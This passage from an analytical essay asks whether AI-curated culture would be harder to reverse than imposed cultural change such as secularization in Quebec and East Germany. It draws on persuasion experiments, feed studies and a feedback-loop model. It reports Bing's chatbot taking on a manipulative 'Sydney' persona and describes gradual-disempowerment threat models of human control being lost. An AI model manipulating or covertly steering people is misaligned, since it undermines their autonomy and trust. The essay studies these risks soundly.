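This explanation fits Quebec after the 1970s less well. By then there was little pressure to attend Mass, but Catholic baby boomers kept leaving for another thirty years, most of them after years in which they could have stopped without much disapproval. The parents behind the fall in baptisms after 2000 had grown up after the pressure weakened.

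East Germany is a more serious problem, because there is some independent evidence of what people would have done without pressure. In 1990 the share of people with no religion was about six times as high in East Germany as in West Germany. Even if earlier regional differences would have put the eastern share at 30% in a free country, it should have fallen by more than half after 1990. Instead, even more people left the churches.

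Defenders of the argument can reply that forty years of communism had changed what East Germans wanted, so by 1990 they were already doing what they would do without pressure. That is probably true, but it means people have no fixed level to return to. Pressure can change what parents want for their children and what those children come to want for themselves, and both changes remain when the pressure ends.

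In Quebec, too, generations of Catholic schooling and social expectations had presumably produced many sincere believers as well as reluctant churchgoers. The end of this pressure explains why the reluctant ones left, but not why the sincere ones had so few religious grandchildren.

Removing pressure therefore explains fast changes among adults who already wanted something different. Slower changes depend more on what parents teach and what children see around them. Whether a forced change reverses would then depend on how many people still want the old way of life when the force ends. Enough people in Russia still wanted it to make a difference, but very few in East Germany did.

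### Whether a lasting change is a bad one

People may keep to a new way of life because they have good reasons to prefer it, or because they have adjusted to having no alternative. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined the second possibility in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when they change to fit what people can get, through a process people do not notice or control.

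Some East Germans may have formed such preferences. A man who wants to become an engineer and learns that belonging to a church would hurt his chances may gradually decide that religion never meant much to him. He sincerely believes this, but he might have kept his faith if it had not threatened his career.

Religious commitment can also be adaptive, meaning that people come to prefer it because their alternatives are limited. A woman in a Quebec village in 1950 who could not stop attending Mass without upsetting her family may have come to like it for that reason. If she stopped once it became acceptable, her earlier attachment looks more adaptive than her later choice. The preference people had first is therefore not necessarily the authentic one.

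Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning. Suppose someone who prefers the countryside moves to a city and comes to prefer city life. If she has merely adapted, she should prefer the countryside again after moving back. If she has tried both and learned that the city suits her better, she should still prefer the city. By this test, persistence can be a sign of informed choice, since adaptive preferences should tend to reverse once the lost option is available again.

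The test works best for people who have experienced both ways of life. Many Quebecers who stopped going to Mass in the 1960s had gone every week since childhood, and could have gone back on any Sunday. That they stayed away is fairly good evidence that they preferred not to go, even though habit and the example of friends probably played a part. East Germans born in the 1960s are harder to judge because most had never practised a religion. Churches were open to them after 1990, but their lack of interest could reflect a considered judgment or simply unfamiliarity.

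Unfamiliarity with a religion does not show that people were harmed either. Everyone grows up without most of the world's religions, and people do not usually count this as a loss. Showing harm would require further evidence, such as that people would have chosen differently if they had known the alternative well, or that they are worse off in ways they themselves care about. A change can last whether people lost something valuable or found something they like better.

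## Whether AI-curated culture would be harder to reverse than imposed culture

AI-curated culture is the texts, images, music, news and conversation that AI systems select or produce for a particular person. Most people take it up by opening an app, and nobody threatens them if they don't, so it looks more like Quebec's secularization than the Soviet Union's. No published work seems to compare it with secularization, so the comparison here is an inference. One way to test it is to ask whether AI curation shares the features that could make a religious decline last.

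### Culture in the theory of gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and voting and consumer choice will lose much of their force. The paper argues that this loss of control could be "effectively irreversible".

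The harm an idea did to its followers used to limit how far it spread. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had no children to bring up in the faith and have almost died out. AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas without belonging to any human community, so an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed people. New ideas would also arrive faster than people could learn to resist them, the way most adults have learned to distrust advertising. Network effects would make it hard to stay out once everyone else's conversation runs through AI systems.

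People's values would also change, which is the central argument of Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026). Sahoo argues that AI systems displace people by making cultural works, choosing which works reach whom, and replacing other people as partners in conversation. He calls the result memetic capture, a process that ends with a culture that no longer serves people and with people who cannot recognize that this has happened. People know when they lose a job to a machine, but if their tastes and convictions drift, they may notice only that they want different things now. Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem, and it resembles the adaptive preferences that Elster described.

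This argument is hard to test because almost any evidence fits it. Complaints about AI-made culture would count as resistance to capture, and contentment as a sign that capture has already succeeded. Sahoo's evidence that capture has begun is also thin. He treats the claim that recommendation algorithms have radicalized politics and shifted elections as established, but cites only a work from 2014.

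His policy proposals are more useful here because they include metrics that do not depend on how people feel. He would track the share of widely consumed works made by people, the share of curation decisions made by people, how much people interact with each other instead of with AI systems, and how varied AI-made culture is. Citizens' assemblies would then set binding rules for new uses of AI before companies released them. The timing matters because if an assembly met after values had shifted, its members would share the new values.

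### The case that societies would push back

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out society's response. He finds that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Neither leaves much room for people to see what is happening and organize against it.

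Jedlička describes several processes that could change the course of events. What people believe about AI can matter as much as what it does, just as depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Beliefs can then turn into movements, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects two opposed camps, one whose income depends on AI and another that has lost work or independence to it. He also expects AI to spread unevenly because the European Union, China and the United States regulate it differently.

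People may grow attached to an AI companion and defend it, or they may feel that it limits their freedom and rebel, as the theory of reactance predicts. Jedlička concludes more broadly that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before such AI exists, and that this upheaval could redirect or stop its development. He calls this a "social singularity".

Parts of his argument count against reversibility. He points out that early choices can become very hard to undo, as when an 1846 law settled the width of Britain's railway tracks, and thinks that early decisions about training data and rules may have similarly lasting effects on later AI systems. He also accepts that a gradual scenario could continue for a long time before any unrest, and that societies are not guaranteed to escape a technological trap because they have escaped others before.

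Jedlička is right that a scenario without opposition is incomplete, but his examples of resistance mostly concern jobs and pay, where the loss is easy to see. They don't address Sahoo's point that cultural change may produce no feeling of loss. Quebec's experience partly supports Sahoo, since the Church gave up its schools and hospitals with little resistance and no mass movement tried to bring people back to church. Yet everyone in Quebec could see the churches emptying. People can know that a culture is disappearing and not mind enough to stop it, which is a different problem from being unable to notice. The uneven spread Jedlička describes would help only if people wanted to go back. After 1990, East Germans had functioning West German churches next door, and few joined them.

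### Influence without a visible coercer

When the Soviet state closed a church, believers knew whom to blame. An AI recommendation system curates culture without threats, so people have little to resist and a later government has no penalty to abolish. This does not establish that the system's influence lasts, and most experiments have tested only a single conversation.

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Their advantage seems to come from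 writing more, at 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than coached debaters.

In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again, and most of the effect had gone. Two smaller experiments with shorter follow-ups found no fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking to an AI system made 400 people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had about 50 people discuss moral judgments with a chatbot that was trying to change them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) lies in between, with a follow-up after one month.

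| What the conversation was meant to change | Effect right afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions, AI persuader | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Policy opinions, human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5–10 months, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Policy opinions, GPT-4o | Not comparable | 36–42% of the first effect after one month |
| Intellectual humility | 0.187 on the study's scale | 0.187 after two weeks |
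| Moral judgments | 0.107 on the study's index | 0.128 after two weeks |

The moral judgments result is the weakest, because the later difference barely reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers. The political results suggest that influence fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Roughly 15% remained after ten months, whereas almost nothing would have remained if influence had fallen to about 40% of its previous level every month. The two figures come from different experiments and different AI systems, so this is only a rough indication.

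Changing people's opinions also doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style and found that those that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI system ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers could detect neither effect on a new decision to donate.

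These results are evidence against the idea that influence lasts simply because it is unforced. But AI-curated culture would involve daily contact for years, and nobody knows whether the small lasting effects of many conversations would add up. They might cancel out if different AI systems argued for different views.

### A feed that left something behind

An experiment on the social media platform X found an influence that continued after its source was gone. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users in 2023 to either a chronological feed or one chosen by an algorithm for seven weeks. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia.

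X users whom the researchers moved from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues. According to a quotation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a blog post about the research, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. But moving users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one produced no comparable shift in the other direction.

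The accounts people followed seem to explain this. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following them after the algorithm was gone. This is a small and fairly mechanical case of hysteresis, because those accounts kept supplying new posts, whereas people who had talked with AI persuaders were left with only a memory of the conversation.

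The result has an important weakness as evidence of irreversibility. Users had chosen their own feeds before the experiment, so those who had the algorithm switched on may have differed from those who had it switched off. If the algorithm had never affected the second group, switching it off would also have produced no change. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which switched the algorithm off and found no political effects, are ambiguous in the same way. Seven weeks is also a short time for any effect to fade.

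Party loyalty did not change in either direction. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that deep political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues.

### Who would teach the next generation

Religious decline lasts when parents stop passing on their religion. AI curation could similarly interrupt teaching if children learned from AI systems what they used to learn from parents, teachers and friends, or if adults lost skills they would otherwise have taught.

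Some evidence suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were true. They were more accurate while an AI system helped them, but when they judged new items without it later in the same session, their accuracy fell from week to week, and faster than their accuracy before receiving help. Tiredness may explain part of this decline, and judging headlines for four weeks is very different from raising a generation on AI-curated culture.

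Evidence about children is even more limited. Jedlička describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children lived with small robots designed for touch and warmth. Within days, the children bonded with the robots and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away, although the robots could not speak. The experiment makes it plausible that a talking AI system could become important to a child, but it does not show that the child would learn less from her parents.

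When a Soviet change of alphabet cut young Muslims in Central Asia off from religious books, nobody could easily restore what they had missed. An AI system, by contrast, can explain Islamic prayer or the Catholic catechism to anyone who asks, so the content of an older culture is less likely to disappear. But it can't replace a parent who gives something up for a belief. If such credibility-enhancing displays matter as much as some researchers think, a society could keep perfect records of a way of life and still fail to pass it on, as happened with the catechism in Quebec's schools.

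The interruption is therefore possible but unproven. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so nobody who has had conversational AI since birth has reached the age at which people usually keep or leave their parents' religion. Any effect through upbringing would not be visible in adults until the 2040s.

### What happens to older institutions

People can return to a culture more easily if its institutions survive, including its newspapers, publishers, theatres, schools and clubs. AI systems could take away these institutions' income by producing similar work more cheaply, and their audience by recommending something else. In the X experiment, the algorithm demoted posts by traditional news outlets, which is weak evidence that recommendations could take away an audience. The experiment doesn't show that any newspaper closed as a result.

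Groups can also come to depend on a platform while keeping their buildings and members. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026) quotes a youth coordinator at a Queensland parish who worried, the day before the ban began, that it was "really hard to reach young people without social media". The parish had moved some of its activity onto the platforms, and a group like that would have to rebuild older ways of keeping in touch if it gave up AI curation.

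Keeping institutions open may not be enough to reverse a cultural change, since open churches brought few people back in Quebec or East Germany. Similarly, a surviving newspaper would not bring back readers who no longer wanted one. Losing institutions would do more harm where skills are hard to recover. A country without working journalists could not quickly train new ones, even if people wanted to read their work.

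### Feedback from other users and from the models

In the tipping-point model, a decline is hard to reverse when people strongly want to match those around them. Social media clearly has some of this feedback, since people use a platform largely because their friends do. Experiments that change one person's feed at a time tend to miss this feedback. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) explains that a user with a chronological feed still sees posts that the algorithm showed to friends, who then shared them. To learn what would happen without the algorithm, researchers would have to remove it for everyone.

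*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) analyses a whole debate instead of separate users, and finds that a chronological feed consistently makes the debate less segregated, although Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on how individuals felt about the opposing party. Some effects of curation may therefore exist only at the level of the network, and some of those may be reversible.

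AI systems add a second kind of feedback, because companies train them partly on what users write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how this could go wrong. In the model, many users each estimate an unknown number from their own imperfect measurements. An AI system learns their estimates, combines them and reports the result. Each user treats this report as new evidence, although it already includes her own earlier estimate, so she counts that estimate twice. In the next round, the AI system learns from the double-counted estimate.

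Suppose there are *n* users, the AI system gives each user's estimate a weight of *a* compared with its own, and each user gives the AI system's report a weight of *b*. The loop amplifies itself when

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Confidence then grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so chance errors from the early rounds become fixed and later measurements hardly matter. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, so even a huge number of users does not guarantee that a society is above the threshold.

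They describe the resulting false belief as irreversible, but their equations imply that it lasts only as long as the loop between users and the AI system. Each user in the model also keeps a private estimate based only on her own measurements. If all users stopped trusting the system, they would go straight back to their private estimates, which by then would be quite accurate. Churchgoers in the village did something similar when they hid their faith and returned to church as soon as the penalty ended. Real people probably do not keep such a clear record of what they would have thought on their own, and to the extent that they don't, the change would be harder to undo than the model implies.

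Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions on topics from an internet forum, such as the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and consulted an authority whose only information was the agents' own beliefs. Opinions on Ginsburg began in two opposed camps and converged on nearly one view after 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority, and a language model may follow such an instruction more obediently than a person would.

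Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in people's messages dropped suddenly when new versions came out, and stayed lower. In some cases variety increased over time, perhaps because people learned to use the systems for more purposes. A new version can also attract different users or different tasks, so the drops do not prove that the models narrowed anyone's thinking.

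### Whether people write and choose more alike

Experiments on writing are better at isolating cause and effect. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas higher, but those stories were more similar to one another. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about cultural topics with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans.

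The narrowing depends on how companies build the system. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found in 2023 that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with an earlier model without this training. All three experiments measured what people wrote with AI help, so they do not show whether the narrowing would reverse if people stopped using AI.

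Personalized recommendations can have a different effect, narrowing what each person chooses while making people less alike. In a field experiment on Spotify, David Holtz and colleagues recommended podcasts to some users based on their individual tastes, and to others based on what was popular among people of similar age and background. The personalized recommendations narrowed the range of podcasts each person heard by about 12% but widened the range across all users by about 6%.

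### Where AI curation differs from secularization

Secularization moved whole populations in roughly the same direction. A Quebecer who stopped going to Mass joined a growing majority, which made it easier for the next person to stop. If personalization sends people in different directions, there may be no majority to join, and the pull that keeps a society at its new level would be weaker. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalized AI merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, though, a system that learns from a single user amplifies errors only if *a* × *b* is greater than 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. With 100 users, the product needs to exceed only 0.01. An AI system designed to agree with its user might still meet the stricter condition.

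Division could also hinder a return. Reviving a shared culture takes many people who want the same thing at the same time, and people with nothing in common might find this harder than Russians did when they returned to Orthodoxy.

AI curation also differs in that a few companies control it. A company can change overnight what hundreds of millions of people see, whereas no single decision could restore Quebec's religious practice. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested such changes by altering the feeds of consenting social media users in 2024. Its 9,386 participants received either their usual feed or one of five alternatives, four of which were designed to reduce polarization. The paper reports that polarization can fall without a loss of engagement. AI curation resembles coerced atheism more than Quebec's change in that a central authority could reverse its policy.

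Whoever controls a system does not control everything that has already come out of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative persona called Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies suppressed such behaviour. But accounts of Sydney had spread through news stories and social media posts, and Sahoo reports that researchers could later prompt other companies' models into behaving like Sydney. The accounts that X users went on following are another example. A company might also not want to reverse a change that earns it money, and a small group that can undo a change can also stop others from undoing it.

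It is also unclear whether people accept this influence willingly. People who opened X chose the app, but most probably didn't choose a feed that favoured conservative activists. Participants in the persuasion experiments agreed to a conversation, but they could barely detect false claims. The correlation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up was only 0.05. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. People can accept a service without accepting every change it makes to their opinions, much as Quebecers chose whether to attend Mass but not who ran the hospital.

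Hidden steering could be easier to reverse than an open change of preference, because people who discover it may feel tricked and want their old views back. Evidence for this is weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But people who see such a label learn only that a machine wrote the message, and they might react more strongly if they learned that someone had used the machine to steer them.

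### Australia's limit on social media for children

Social media came before conversational AI and uses algorithms to select what people see, so recent age limits on it are an early test of whether a society can reverse a habit it took up freely. Australia's limit, which took effect on 10 December 2025, requires platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. It does not penalize the children or their parents.

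Within days the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but a child can have several accounts, and many children soon opened new ones. The government's eSafety Commissioner is following more than 4,000 families over two years. The first results, for children aged 10 to 15, compare December with the following March.

| Measure | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
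| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children using messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

After Australia banned social media for under-16s, about a fifth of the children who had accounts no longer had one, but only about one user in twenty had stopped using social media. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that most children who had accounts before the ban either kept them or made new ones. The commissioner blames weak age checks, and about half of those who kept an account said nobody had asked their age. Children did not turn to AI chatbots instead; *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in chatbot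 use.

Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* describes an independent University of Newcastle study, published in The BMJ, that followed 408 people aged 12 to 17. Three months after the ban began, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. The researchers found insufficient evidence of a substantial early effect. Their usage figure is slightly higher than the commissioner's, probably in part because their sample excluded 10- and 11-year-olds.

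Weak enforcement explains much of this, so the results are not yet good evidence of how a properly enforced limit would work. In September Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government has compared the limit to a minimum drinking age. Such a law can be worth having even if many teenagers break it. Peer pressure works against the limit while four in five children still use the platforms. If that share fell far enough, peer pressure could start to favour the limit, which is what some campaigners hope for when they speak of changing the social norm.

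Australia is also an imperfect test because adults are trying to reverse a habit for children but not for themselves. The limit is coercive, even though the penalties fall on companies. Some of the children's response resembles what happened under religious persecution, in that parents now know less about what their children do online. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* describes a High Court challenge to the law. One witness, a teenager who was 15 when the law took effect, calls social media "the modern town square". Reversal by law can also meet resistance, as in France, where the top court blocked a ban for children under 15.

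Australia's politics are more encouraging for anyone who doubts the reflexivity problem. Polls show that the vast majority of Australians support the limit, and both main parties voted for it. Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who first proposed it, complains that the companies are "dictating who sees what". Many years of algorithmic feeds therefore had not stopped Australians from objecting to them or blaming the companies.

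But most of the adults who object grew up before social media and can compare a childhood with it to one without it. Parents who had feeds from the age of ten won't be able to make that comparison and may object less. The children who were still too young for an account when the limit began are therefore the more informative group. If most of them reach 16 without opening one, the country will again have a generation that knows what it is like to grow up without social media.
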